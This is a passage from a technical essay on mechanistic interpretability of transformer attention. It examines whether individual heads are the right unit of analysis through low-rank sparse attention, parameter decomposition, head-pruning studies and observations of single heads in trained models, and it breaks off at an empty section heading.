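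Freezing the attention patterns also assumes part of the division into heads that is being tested. Every pattern in the transcoder is a combination of patterns from the original softmaxes, so the method cannot show that a different set of softmaxes would describe the layer better. At most, it can show that behaviours cross head boundaries when the original heads' attention patterns are held fixed.

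### Units that learn their own patterns

Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, relaxes this restriction. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replace an attention layer with thousands of units that have their own queries and keys. Each unit produces an ordinary softmax pattern, but reads only one direction of the residual stream and writes only one. For a unit that reads direction v and writes direction o, the activation at position t is

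z(t) = A(t, 1)(x_1 · v) + … + A(t, t)(x_t · v)

and the unit's output is z(t) times o. At each position, the layer keeps only the units with the largest activations and discards the rest.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the original layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate pairs of query and key matrices | 96 | 256 |
| Active units per token | 64 | 128 |
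| Parameters in the original layer | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters in the Lorsa layer | 18 million | 512 million |

Lorsa saves parameters by having 64 units share each pair of query and key matrices in the smaller model, and 128 in the larger one. He and colleagues acknowledge that such a group is almost the same as an ordinary head, except that only a limited number of its output directions can be active. So in terms of attention patterns, Lorsa replaces 12 heads with 96 rather than 6,000.

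The units often do narrower versions of jobs that researchers had already found in heads. One performs induction only for the word "you", and two heads in the original layer contribute to it almost equally. In Llama, when the prompt is "36+62=", three units respond to the first number. One detects a number from 27 to 43, another a last digit of 4, 5 or 6, and the third a last digit of 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three. In the 2026 conference version, He and colleagues also report induction units that match characters rather than whole tokens.

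To measure how the units relate to the original heads, the researchers expressed each unit's output in terms of the heads' outputs, averaged over more than a million tokens, and counted how many heads were needed to account for 90 percent of it. In Pythia, about half of the units needed one head, a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three, and the rest needed more. The paper's main text puts the share of units spread over several heads at about 25 percent, which matches the share that needed at least three.

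Other experiments suggest that the original heads limit how far the layer can be simplified. Lorsa's error rose sharply when it had fewer separate query-key pairs than the original layer had heads, or when those pairs were narrower than the original heads. Under the uniqueness theorem, some heads could still effectively merge on real text. If many had merged in Pythia, a substitute should have worked with fewer query-key pairs.

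He and colleagues also copied the original query and key matrices into Lorsa and kept them fixed, so that every unit had to use the attention pattern of one original head. This left 12.4 percent of the variation in the layer's output unexplained, compared with 11.3 percent when Lorsa learned its patterns from a random start. The researchers conclude that the learned matrices capture something the original ones don't, but the difference is small. It can still be compatible with the large advantage of mixed heads in Anthropic's experiment, because Anthropic compared the number of active features at equal error. Extra features often reduce the error only slightly, so a small difference in error can correspond to a large difference in the number of features.

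Lorsa is still an incomplete account of the layer. Most of its units are inactive, and its error is generally higher than that of a sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer, partly because the autoencoder receives the output it must reconstruct, which makes its task easier. In a test where GPT-4o tried to explain units and predict their behaviour, Lorsa scored better in six comparisons and worse in three, with no significant difference in the other 15. Units that share queries and keys sometimes have no clear connection in meaning, so it is doubtful that each can be understood by itself.

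Initialization may also affect how closely the units follow the heads. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) assigns an equal share of Lorsa units to each original head and initializes each unit's weights from directions that its head actively uses. Units that start inside one head may be less likely to spread over several, so it would be useful to repeat the 90 percent count with both kinds of initialization.

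### Features that span layers

If the head is the wrong unit, the layer might be too. Jermyn and colleagues tested this by training sparse autoencoders on value vectors, which contain the information that heads can move. They chose layers 4 and 10 of the 18-layer model because these contained its clearest induction heads. They trained one autoencoder on the values of all the heads in layer 4, another on those in layer 10, and a third on both sets together. At equal error, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined.

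The researchers considered this significant evidence that attention representations span layers. But we would also expect half if both layers read the same features from the residual stream. A feature present at layer 4 may still be there at layer 10. The joint autoencoder can represent it once, while the separate ones must represent it twice. Each head also computes a value for every token, even one that no later position attends to. The result therefore shows that heads in different layers have access to much of the same information, but not that they move it as part of one behaviour.

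Another approach is to train an autoencoder on the attention layer's output. It can find a feature regardless of which combination of heads produced it, and each head's contribution can vary between texts. Jermyn and colleagues found features for induction and for succession, which means going from one item in a series to the next. They also built a version that spans layers, which somewhat improved the tradeoff between error and number of features. However, the autoencoder does not capture how the heads compute their attention patterns.

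Features that span layers can also hide intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this for transcoders that replace layers of neurons and can write to several later layers. In a toy model that computes a logical function in several steps, the transcoder could replace the chain of steps with a sum of direct connections from input to output. This reproduced the model's behaviour but gave a wrong explanation of how the model computed it. A cross-layer attention feature could have the same problem if one head's output affects where a later head attends.

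### Why a head attends where it does

Jermyn and colleagues regarded the formation of attention patterns as the main unsolved problem. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, for example, most of the interesting computation is choosing which answer to attend to. They tried to rebuild a head's attention scores from features that each paired one query-side direction with one key-side direction, but struggled to reproduce the patterns accurately with a reasonable number of active features. Roughly a thousand induction features contributed nearly all of the result, however many features were available. When the features could write to several heads, many of the other features cancelled out. The researchers suspected that single directions were too simple, and turned to features with several dimensions on each side.

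In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, took a different approach that leaves the heads intact. They first use sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream as a sum of features. If the reading position contains feature directions f_i with strengths a_i, and the other position contains directions g_j with strengths b_j, then a head's score is

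sum over all i and j of a_i b_j (f_i W_QK g_jᵀ)

plus terms for biases and reconstruction error. Each term gives the contribution of one pair of features. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs made the score high or low.

The method also calculates how much each head contributes to the connection between a feature in one layer and a feature in the next. This depends on the head's attention weight and on how strongly its OV matrix turns one feature into the other. The earlier graphs in *Circuit Tracing* allowed connections across several layers, which can pass through many combinations of heads. With 12 heads per layer and the option of skipping each layer, there are 13⁵ = 371,293 routes across five layers. Introducing features at every layer avoids this problem. Kamath and colleagues had also tried multi-token transcoders and autoencoders on attention outputs for this purpose, but these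 models' errors accumulated from layer to layer.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku reads a text about "Aunt Sally" and has to predict the name after a later "Aunt". The relevant heads attend to "Sally" partly because it is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers suppressed the feature for aunts' and uncles' names on the key side of selected heads, the model began to predict generic aunt names instead. This required intervening on roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when the researchers froze the attention patterns of the others, which suggests that other heads normally compensate. The behaviour is clearly distributed across heads, but part of that spread is backup that becomes visible only under intervention.

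Individual heads matter more in another example. When the model had to say whether a banana is yellow, some heads attended from the colour to "banana" if the two matched, and others did so if they didn't. Changing the colour features that reached these heads reversed the answer. Scaling up the output of a single head could also reverse it, though scaling up several together had a stronger effect. The same heads seemed to distinguish 18+5=23 from 18+6=23. The QK matrices of the matching heads have mostly positive eigenvalues and those of the others mostly negative ones, so the contrast is visible in the weights without choosing any features. That would be surprising if these heads were only arbitrary pieces of a larger computation.

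This method explains attention scores better than it explains attention patterns, because the softmax makes the attention to each position depend on the scores of all the others. A head may attend to one word mainly because another word received a low score, and the researchers still have to look for such cases by hand. Because the method keeps the heads, it also can't test whether they are the best units. It can show that several heads contribute to the same connection, but it doesn't compare heads with another way of dividing the computation.

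Two other methods also keep heads. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) looks for features in the singular vectors of individual heads, as Franco and Crovella did in GPT-2 small. In its toy model, a few singular directions account for attention only when the tokens contain a relevant pair of features. This sparsity generally increased during training in Pythia heads that help complete a sentence with the right name. This is evidence that training organizes the inside of a head around features, even though the layer's function does not determine the head's coordinates.

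*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains an existing model further to make its attention sparse. Afterwards, far fewer heads were needed to explain 90 percent of the model's behaviour on a copying task, in both GPT-2 and OLMo. In GPT-2, heads from the sixth layer onward also almost stopped attending to the first token, where heads often put attention they don't need elsewhere. Copying was therefore probably spread over so many heads because ordinary training doesn't discourage it, rather than because copying requires them. But this result comes from a changed model, so it doesn't show what division was right for the original.

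### A good fit and a true mechanism

A substitute can match a layer's outputs while computing them differently. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) describes a layer that takes the absolute value of each input number. This requires only two neurons per number, one for positive values and one for negative values, and a transcoder trained on varied inputs finds these neurons. Olah then made 5 percent of the training inputs identical, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra feature that detected this input and produced the whole answer, although the original layer contains no such feature. It learned this feature because training penalizes active features, and this one replaced three.

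The comparison between mixed and single-head features also depends on the number of active features. A feature that can combine heads allows more shortcuts of this kind, so part of its advantage might come from them rather than from the layer's own organization. Olah removed the false feature in the toy example by also training the transcoder to match how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input. A similar requirement for attention would test whether mixed features keep their advantage when they must respond to such changes as the original heads do.

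Another test is to put the substitute back into the model and compare its predictions with the original model's. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), a study of neurons, distinguishes how closely a substitute reconstructs a layer's output from how well the whole model works with the substitute in place. A small reconstruction error may still remove something that later layers depend on, and a larger one may do little harm. The factor of two to four comes from reconstruction, so we don't know whether it would be the same for the model's predictions.

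Counts of these units are also hard to interpret, because each feature of an output autoencoder, multi-token transcoder or Lorsa layer writes in only one direction. Luger and colleagues point out that this splits behaviours such as copying and succession, which move many kinds of information, into many features. An ordinary head with 64 output directions would need at least 64 such units even if it did only one job. Finding more features than heads is therefore weak evidence of attention superposition. The splitting also affects Lorsa's figures for how widely units are spread across heads, since one copying behaviour shared by three heads could appear as hundreds of units that each draw on three heads. Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, expects methods that decompose the weights to avoid this splitting.

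After the 2025 experiments, Jermyn and colleagues wrote that they were more confident language models have attention superposition across both heads and layers. By May 2026, Luger and colleagues, including Jermyn, still suspected that some attentional features were spread over several heads, but had no confirmed example. They wanted to see a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but becomes clear when a few heads are viewed together.

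The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has combined Lorsa with transcoders for the neurons. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users trace how these units interact in the language model Qwen3-1.7B. Its graphs use Lorsa units in place of heads and list the pairs of features that make each unit attend where it does. Luger and colleagues suggest trying the existing decompositions on a few early heads that people already understand. One candidate is the head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that handles years, long words and line breaks. They expect a good decomposition to divide it into three features.

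## Language-model weights decomposed without regard to heads

A transcoder or a Lorsa layer computes with its own learned weights, so it can match an attention layer's output without working the way that layer does. Parameter decomposition instead splits the model's own weights into pieces that sum to the original. It does this without regard to heads, so a piece may have weight in one head or in all of them. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues split the weights of a whole language model this way and found two attention behaviours that each involve most of a layer's heads.

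### Pieces that the model can do without

The first version of the method split all of a network's weights at once into large components, each meant to hold one mechanism. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* gives the example of the stored fact that the sky is blue, which could be spread across many neurons. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced these components with small pieces of individual matrices, which take up much less memory. The 2026 version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), builds on these pieces.

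VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces plus a small remainder. Each piece outputs one fixed vector, scaled by how much of one direction is present in the piece's input. A second neural network uses the model's activations to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the model needs each piece at each position in a text. One part of the training objective pushes these estimates down, so that few pieces count as needed. Another part requires the model's predictions to stay nearly the same when the unneeded pieces are scaled down by any amounts, in any combination. Some of the combinations used in training are random, and others come from a search for those that change the predictions most.

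Testing combinations matters for attention because two heads can cancel each other's effects, as in Anthropic's model of conditional skip-trigrams. Removing both heads' contributions would then change nothing, but removing only one would change the prediction. A method that only removed all the supposedly unneeded pieces together could wrongly classify both as unneeded.

The same requirement discourages pieces that memorize particular inputs, like the false feature in Olah's toy example. If several narrow pieces each did the same job on different inputs, switching them all on would make the output too large. In a test of this, the number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 even when the researchers allowed eight times as many.

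The model has 67 million parameters and four layers, each with six heads of width 128. The main decomposition allowed 38,912 pieces across 24 matrices, and about 10,000 stayed in use. On average, the model needed 205 pieces at each position.

### Six scores from one pair

Most of the analysis of attention concerns layer 1, the second of the four layers, where relatively few pieces stayed in use:

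| Matrix in layer 1 | Live pieces | What one of them responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 15 | Forms of "to be" and similar verbs |
| Key | 48 | The word "it" |
| Value | 226 | "And", "or", "but" and "&" |
| Output | 97 | Titles and introductions, especially of scientific papers |

A query piece reads one direction v_q of the residual stream and writes a vector u_q with 768 entries. The first 128 entries go to the first head, the next 128 to the second, and so on. Write u_q^h for the block that goes to head h, and use the same notation for a key piece. The pair then adds

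(x_t · v_q) (x_s · v_k) · u_q^h R_(t−s) (u_k^h)ᵀ

to head h's score between the reading position t and an earlier position s, where R holds the rotations of the model's rotary position encoding. The first two factors say how strongly the two tokens activate the pieces, and they are the same in all six heads. The last factor is a number that depends only on the head and the distance. One pair can therefore raise a score in one head, lower it in another and have no effect in a third.

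The 15 × 48 = 720 pairs sum to the head's full score, apart from the remainders. Because there are only 15 query pieces, the part of each head's QK matrix that they rebuild has rank at most 15, although the head's width would allow 128. All six heads use the same 15 query-side directions to compute where to attend.

But each head applies its own softmax. Suppose there are only two tokens to attend to, and a pair adds 4 to the previous token's score in one head and 1 in another. If the other token has a score of 0 in the first head, that head gives the previous token a weight of 0.98. If other pairs give the other token a score of 3 in the second head, that head gives the previous token a weight of only 0.12. So a pair that contributes to both heads may determine the attention pattern of only one.

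### Attention to recent tokens

Head 1 in this layer puts about 60 percent of its attention on the previous token. Researchers would usually call it a previous-token head and study it by itself, but most of the other heads also give recent tokens a good deal of weight.

The largest query piece and the largest key piece in the layer are both involved. The model needs the query piece on 96.7 percent of tokens and the key piece on 99.8 percent. Both have the most weight in head 1 but also have substantial weight in other heads. Their contribution to the attention scores in head 1 and several other heads is strongest at short distances and becomes weak or negative at longer ones.

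Bushnaq and colleagues then removed query pieces one at a time. Removing the large one greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query piece had no distinguishable effect on this attention. The researchers also subtracted only this pair's contribution from the scores, leaving the query piece's interactions with other keys in place, and the attention to recent tokens disappeared. This is strong evidence that several heads depend on the same pair.

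To find out whether the heads also move the same information, the researchers compared the subspaces that the heads' OV matrices read from. On their scale, 1 means that two heads read the same directions equally strongly, and 0 means that they share none. Two random heads of this size would score about 0.14 if every direction counted equally, but the researchers gave more weight to directions in which the activations vary more, so they calculated a new random baseline. They left out head 4, which seemed to have little to do with recent tokens.

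The subspaces the heads read from overlapped about as much as those of random matrices or slightly less, and the subspaces they write to overlapped about as much or slightly more. The researchers suggest that using several heads may let the layer carry more information forward from recent tokens than one head could. That is plausible, since one head can read at most 128 of the 768 dimensions. However, the overlap would also be near the random level if training had not coordinated the heads at all. The comparison mainly rules out that the extra heads are copies of head 1.

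### Attention to punctuation and line breaks

The same query piece also works with another key piece, which responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and common words such as "the" and "and". The model needs this key piece on 16 percent of tokens. Together, the two pieces direct attention to earlier boundaries between parts of a text, which could help the model close a bracket or continue a list.

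The heads attend to boundaries at different distances. Head 4 attends to boundaries many tokens back, while heads 0 and 5 attend to ones a few tokens back. Head 2 attends only mildly to very recent boundaries. In head 1, the main effect seems to be that a boundary token attends more to itself. The pattern in head 3 is less clear but seems to involve a smaller set of boundary tokens.

The six heads' read subspaces again overlap little overall, but all six share some information. The researchers ranked the value pieces for each head by how strongly its OV matrix transmits what that piece reads. A piece that responds to punctuation and another that separates function words from content words were in the top five for every head. So the heads seem to carry some of the same facts about boundaries from different distances, along with information that differs between heads.

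### A common ingredient or a common unit

Goodfire's *Paper Summary* presents both cases as attention algorithms that the method recovers from pairs spread across heads. The scores and removals support the claim that the pairs act in several heads, but they don't show that the heads use a pair to carry out a single algorithm.

Several heads could use the same direction for different purposes. Suppose one head attends from verbs to their subjects, and another attends from verbs to the last comma. Both attention patterns depend on whether the current word is a verb, so both heads read the same direction. But they still do different things, and a description of either need not mention the other. Several heads would form one unit only if their contributions together did something that separate descriptions of each head would miss.

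VPD would probably combine the two verb-readers. Two query pieces that read the same direction can be added to make a single rank-one piece, with each head's vector in that head's block. If the model needs both on the same tokens, combining them halves the penalty. A second penalty, on pieces that are needed too often, favours separating the two only if the model needs them on different tokens. So nothing in VPD specifically favours keeping a piece inside one head, and its penalties often favour extending it across several.

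Pieces with weight in many heads are easy to produce. The query matrix of any layer, even one with random weights, can be written as a sum of 768 rank-one pieces that each read one coordinate of the residual stream and send it to all the heads. So the spread of weight alone is weak evidence. The decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues is informative because so few pieces matter at a time, and because the researchers traced the effects of particular pairs on attention.

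Those effects are more consistent with heads that share information than with heads that work as one unit. The boundary pair gives every head the same information about which tokens are boundaries, and each head uses it at its own range. A later layer might compare the heads to compute how far back a boundary was, in which case the heads would be working together, but nobody has tested this.

The case for a common unit is stronger for recent tokens. If several heads had exactly the same attention pattern and read different subspaces, they would be equivalent to one wider head, split up because head width is fixed. These heads all favour recent tokens, but their patterns are far from identical. The pair might also have a simpler role, which is to give rotary encoding a query and key to rotate. A pair that is active almost everywhere can provide a score that depends mainly on distance, and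 every head that prefers recent tokens could use it for this, whatever else the head does.

The removals can't distinguish these possibilities, because they take the piece out of all six heads at once. Removing one head's block at a time and looking at the model's predictions would be more informative. If the heads do separate jobs, each removal should damage a different set of predictions, and the damage from the single removals should roughly add up to the damage from removing all six blocks. If they do one job together, some removals should matter only in combination.

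Another place to look for a common unit is the output side. The layer never adds its heads' scores together, but it does add their outputs. Let a_i^h be the block that value piece i writes in head h, and let b_j^h be the block that output piece j reads there. Information then passes from piece i to piece j with the combined attention pattern

(a_i^1 · b_j^1) P_1 + … + (a_i^6 · b_j^6) P_6

These coefficients play the same role as the head loadings in Jermyn and colleagues' transcoders, but they come from the model's own weights. A combined pattern that was simple where the six separate ones were not, as in the factored processes, would be direct evidence of a behaviour that belongs to no single head. For the two behaviours here, the researchers instead compared the subspaces of whole heads.

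They also don't equate distributed computation with attention superposition, and the number of pieces isn't enough to determine whether layer 1 has attention superposition. As with transcoder features, 226 value pieces need not correspond to 226 behaviours. The count can also be too low. Suppose a matrix multiplies every vector in a plane by five, and the plane contains three features at equal angles. Three pieces that each multiply their own feature by five would add up to a matrix that multiplies by 7.5. Since the pieces must add up to the original weights, the method can't list these three features separately.

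### A behaviour that stays mostly in one head

A third case in the same layer points the other way. One query piece responds to forms of "to be" and related verbs such as "seem". It works with two key pieces, one for "it" and another that responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Together they make "is" attend back to "it" in "it is unusual" and to "there" in "there is a problem". The query piece also responds to the verb after "she" or "they", but the model usually doesn't need it there, because neither key piece is present.

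Most of this query piece's weight is in head 3, with some in head 5 and very little in the others. In the scores, its interaction with the key piece for "it" is likewise strongest in head 3, small in head 5 and essentially absent elsewhere.

VPD does not favour pieces confined to one head, so this concentration probably comes from the model. It suggests that the division into heads matters more for a specific grammatical pattern than for a general preference for recent tokens. But this is one behaviour in one layer, and the value pieces involved in it are not confined to particular heads. It would help to know how concentrated the other query pieces are, counting only the heads where they change the attention pattern.

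### How reliable the pieces are

The pieces are not yet as removable as they are meant to be. The original model's loss on new text is 2.71. Scaling down the unneeded pieces at random raises it to 2.84, about the loss the original model had after 27 percent of its training. The worst combinations do much more harm. In a search for a damaging combination, the divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness, but argue that full robustness might exclude good decompositions, because a search can exploit slight interference from otherwise inactive parts of the model.

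Different training runs also find different pieces. The researchers matched each piece with the most similar one from a second run, and the average cosine similarity was 0.52 for the directions that pieces read and 0.48 for the vectors they write. For transcoders trained in the usual way, one layer at a time, the corresponding figure was 0.81. The vector that a query piece writes determines its share in each head, so another run might spread the same behaviour over the heads differently. The researchers suspect there may be many equally good decompositions rather than one correct set of mechanisms. In that case, a claim that a behaviour crosses heads would be more convincing if it held in several runs.

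In an online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a commenter worried that the method relies on each piece mattering for only a few tokens, when the most important circuits are probably useful on many. One of the paper's authors replied that the method found the previous-token pair even though it is needed almost everywhere, but agreed that the method would have trouble separating several circuits in one layer if the model used all of them at every position. This limitation directly affects the previous-token result, because if each head had its own mechanism for attending to recent tokens, and all of them were always active and read the same direction, VPD would probably return a single piece that spans the heads.

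It is also unclear whether the method works on larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, compared it with their own method, which ties each piece to a feature of the residual stream and trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output directly. A language model saw four texts on which one piece was active and a fifth on which a different piece was active, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time.

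| Correct answers | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| VPD, counting a piece as active only if its estimated importance is above 0.1 | 53% | 22% | 26% |
| Cao and colleagues' method | 68% | 62% | 57% |

The test used one matrix from each model. Only Qwen's came from an attention layer, and it was an output matrix, so the results provide little evidence about query and key pieces. Cao and colleagues also trained the VPD versions themselves, and VPD's developers might have got better results. Still, the scores for the two larger models are close to chance, so the findings about heads in the 67-million-parameter model may not hold in larger ones.

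Cao and colleagues also applied their method to all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small, using the task in which the model completes a sentence with the right person's name. Their pieces can span heads too, but they computed query-key scores separately for each head. They attributed an output piece to a head only if that head held at least a quarter of the piece's squared read weight. An even spread across the twelve heads would give each about 8 percent. Several pieces that respond to repeated names or sequences passed this threshold in heads that earlier researchers had linked to those behaviours.

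In one of these heads, a query piece for names and a key piece for words that follow names produced most of the attention to the word after an earlier occurrence of the name. When the researchers deleted the pair from the weights, that attention disappeared. However, they recomputed the attention pattern of only that head, although both pieces can also have weight in the other eleven heads. They also started from heads with known roles and looked for matching pieces, which makes agreement between pieces and heads more likely. Bushnaq and colleagues started from the pieces and looked for their effects in every head of the layer, which is the better way to find out how far a behaviour spreads.

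## Single heads examined and removed in trained models

Most of what researchers know about heads comes from examining single heads in trained models, or removing them and measuring what the model loses. These methods are simpler than decomposition, but they assume the division into heads, so they can't compare heads with other possible units. Still, if heads were arbitrary slices of a layer, few of them should make sense individually.

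### What pruning found in 2019

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from two trained models by setting the heads' outputs to zero, with no further training. One model translated English into French and had 16 heads in each attention layer. The other was BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The translation model's encoder, which reads the English sentence, has 96 heads. Removing them one at a time significantly changed translation quality for only eight, and for four of those the translations improved.

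The researchers also reduced one layer at a time to its single best head. This made no significant difference in any layer of BERT. Most layers of the translation model also worked well with one head, but reducing one of the layers that connect the French output to the English input lowered the model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, by 13.6 points from 36. When the researchers removed heads from the whole model, starting with those they estimated to matter least, BERT could lose 40 percent of its heads and the translation model 20 percent without noticeable harm. Performance dropped sharply when they removed more.

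In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) gave each of the 48 encoder heads in an English-to-Russian model a gate, then continued training with a penalty on open gates, which removed most of the heads. Ten heads were enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full model. On film subtitles, four were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU.

With only a fifth of its encoder heads and no retraining, the model that Michel and colleagues tested scored about 30 instead of 36. Voita and colleagues kept about the same share of heads but trained their model further, and it lost almost no performance. The extra training probably explains much of the difference, because it lets the remaining heads take over work from the removed ones. Voita and colleagues saw some functions "drift" to other heads. For example, heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical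 relations as well.

The heads that lasted longest mostly had recognizable functions. Some attended to an adjacent word at least 90 percent of the time, and others linked verbs to their subjects or objects. One head in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence. All of these functions were still present when only 17 heads remained. This is some evidence for the head as a unit, since the heads that could be interpreted individually were also the ones the model needed. But the drift suggests that a function doesn't have to stay in the head where it first developed.

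### What removability implies

A head may be removable because it does nothing on the test texts. It may also duplicate another head, so the model can lose either but not both. Or it may contribute a small share of a behaviour that many heads carry out together. Only this last possibility suggests that the head is the wrong unit, and removing heads one at a time can't distinguish that possibility from the other two.

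*Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) describes heads that attend only to the first token and add almost nothing to the residual stream. Removing them hurts performance little, but resetting their weights and training for a few minutes restored useful attention. The paper therefore calls them dormant rather than redundant. Pruning measures how much a trained head contributes, which can be much less than a head in that place could contribute.

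Whether a head appears redundant also depends on the test. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, removed the 50 strongest induction heads from several language models. The models could still complete ordinary sentences with the right person's name. But when the researchers replaced the names with arbitrary symbols such as "#$", removing these heads reduced accuracy much more than removing 50 random heads. The researchers suggest that the models can rely on memorized facts when the prompt is familiar. In a pruning study that used only the ordinary sentences, these heads would have appeared redundant.

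Song and colleagues also removed larger numbers of heads from two models with 5,120 heads each, and tested them on school maths problems:

| Heads removed | Accuracy of Llama 2 70B | Accuracy of Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 89% |
| 100 induction heads | 21% | 92% |
| 100 random heads | 52% | 90% |
| 250 induction heads | 1% | 51% |
| 250 random heads | 50% | 87% |

Removing the 100 strongest induction heads from Llama 3 did no harm, but removing the 250 strongest did. We would expect this if many heads can do similar work. A small effect from removing one head is therefore weak evidence about whether the model needs that kind of head.

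*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) grouped heads using only the weights, by how well the directions one head writes match those another reads. In one model, a single group contained all five induction heads, and removing it destroyed 94.7 percent of the model's ability to copy from context. Deleting a two-dimensional subspace of the residual stream destroyed 82 to 96 percent of this ability in six models. A behaviour that survives the loss of single heads can therefore still depend on a particular group of heads, or on information they share. This doesn't make the group one unit, because it may include heads that supply the induction heads with input, without which they would all fail.

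Theoretical results also give reason to expect spare heads. Sagitova and colleagues could prune their solvable model to about one head per hidden feature without much loss. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) finds that performance on its test task depends mainly on the combined width of the heads' keys. Dividing that width among several heads reduces interference between the relations the model must keep apart, as long as the heads don't become too narrow. On this account, heads can specialize even when the model has more of them than it needs, so the pruning results are not evidence against specialization.

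### Heads on a wide range of text

Observation has a different weakness, because the results depend on the choice of text. Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, an interactive tool, partly to reduce this problem. It shows where a head attends across a broad sample of text and calculates which pairs of learned features raised a given attention score. They used it to study several heads in Claude Haiku 3.5.

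An induction head gave the clearest result. In a rhyming text, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" by matching features that represent the vowel sound at the end of the line, and its OV matrix copies the line break. This is ordinary induction except that the head matches a sound instead of a word, so one description covers both its QK and OV matrices.

The line-width head also links the pieces of years and of long words. To find out whether its internal vectors distinguish these three jobs, the researchers collected its queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs with the largest effect and plotted each set along the directions in which it varied most. All three plots had separate clusters for years, long words and line breaks. The researchers treat this as a strong hint rather than a test, because the directions with the most variation may not be the ones that affect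 attention.

These jobs can share a head because they rarely compete. Each reading token has its own row of the attention pattern, so two jobs compete only if the same token calls for both. Here the head's job depends on whether the token continues a year, continues a long word or is a line break. A head's single attention pattern is therefore a weaker reason to expect one behaviour per head than it first appears.

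When the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, this relatively simple head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit they had not seen in the attention patterns or the feature pairs. They would like someone to build three separate heads that each do one job and together reproduce the original, which would test more directly whether the head combines three behaviours.

The answer-selection head is harder to classify. Earlier work had studied how it finds the correct option in multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples in the broad sample were multiple-choice questions. It was also active in sentiment classification and in dialogues between two speakers. Each case involved different features, which suggests many behaviours, but in every case the head found and copied content that the model had marked as relevant. Plots of its queries, keys and outputs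 also showed one continuous cloud rather than clusters.

Luger and colleagues then took the feature for "correct answer" and calculated which other features the head's key matrix maps to nearly the same place. The closest ones also marked content as relevant, but in other contexts. These features are almost perpendicular in the residual stream, so the head brings them together. When they did the same with a year feature in the line-width head, the nearest features were all about years.

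The researchers' best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single high-rank behaviour, which connects many kinds of marked content with many situations where that content is needed. If so, counting the features involved would greatly overestimate the number of behaviours. But the researchers examined only a handful of examples and had no description of the head precise enough to test on new text, so this is weak evidence that the head has only one behaviour.

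The researchers only partly understand the last of these heads. It seems to attend between things that don't belong together. For example, it attends from "Madrid" to Messi rather than to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in the same country, although one of them is in a different country. In 98 percent of these sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

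The vectors explain this result. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head's query and key matrices are applied, the average is −0.47 for a country's own cities and about zero for foreign ones. So the head lowers the attention score of cities that match the country. This "same-set suppression" predicts the head's behaviour well on the artificial sentences, but on ordinary text many examples don't clearly fit, and some have nothing to do with places.

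In one puzzling example, a text about a trip to Zambia, the suppression head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87. The weight fell to 0.08 when the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written information about Zambia at the position of the "a". The suppression head was therefore comparing two countries, though this wasn't visible from the words it attended to. A head that looks incoherent may perform several functions or share one with other heads, but it may also perform a single coherent function using information that isn't visible in the text.

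### Several jobs without superposition

Finding several jobs in one head doesn't show that the layer uses superposition. A head might write in one direction when it handles a year and in a perpendicular direction when it handles a long word. A later layer that needs only the years can then read along the first direction and ignore the second, without needing another head to tell the two apart.

A neuron can't do this because it always writes in the same direction, varying only in strength. If it is active for both years and long words, later layers need other neurons to distinguish the two. Luger and colleagues define superposition to include this case. Their definition is looser than one requiring more features than dimensions, since two neurons can share two features even when there are enough dimensions for both. Their point about heads holds under either definition.

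A polysemantic head may therefore still be a real unit of computation. The line-width head is one if it does its three jobs by itself, and an analyst then only has to separate the jobs within it. If each job also depends on parts of other heads, the boundary around the head is in the wrong place. Luger and colleagues have not determined which is true. The head's outputs form separate clusters, so later layers may well be able to tell the jobs apart, but other heads could still contribute to those jobs.

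### Teams and interchangeable heads

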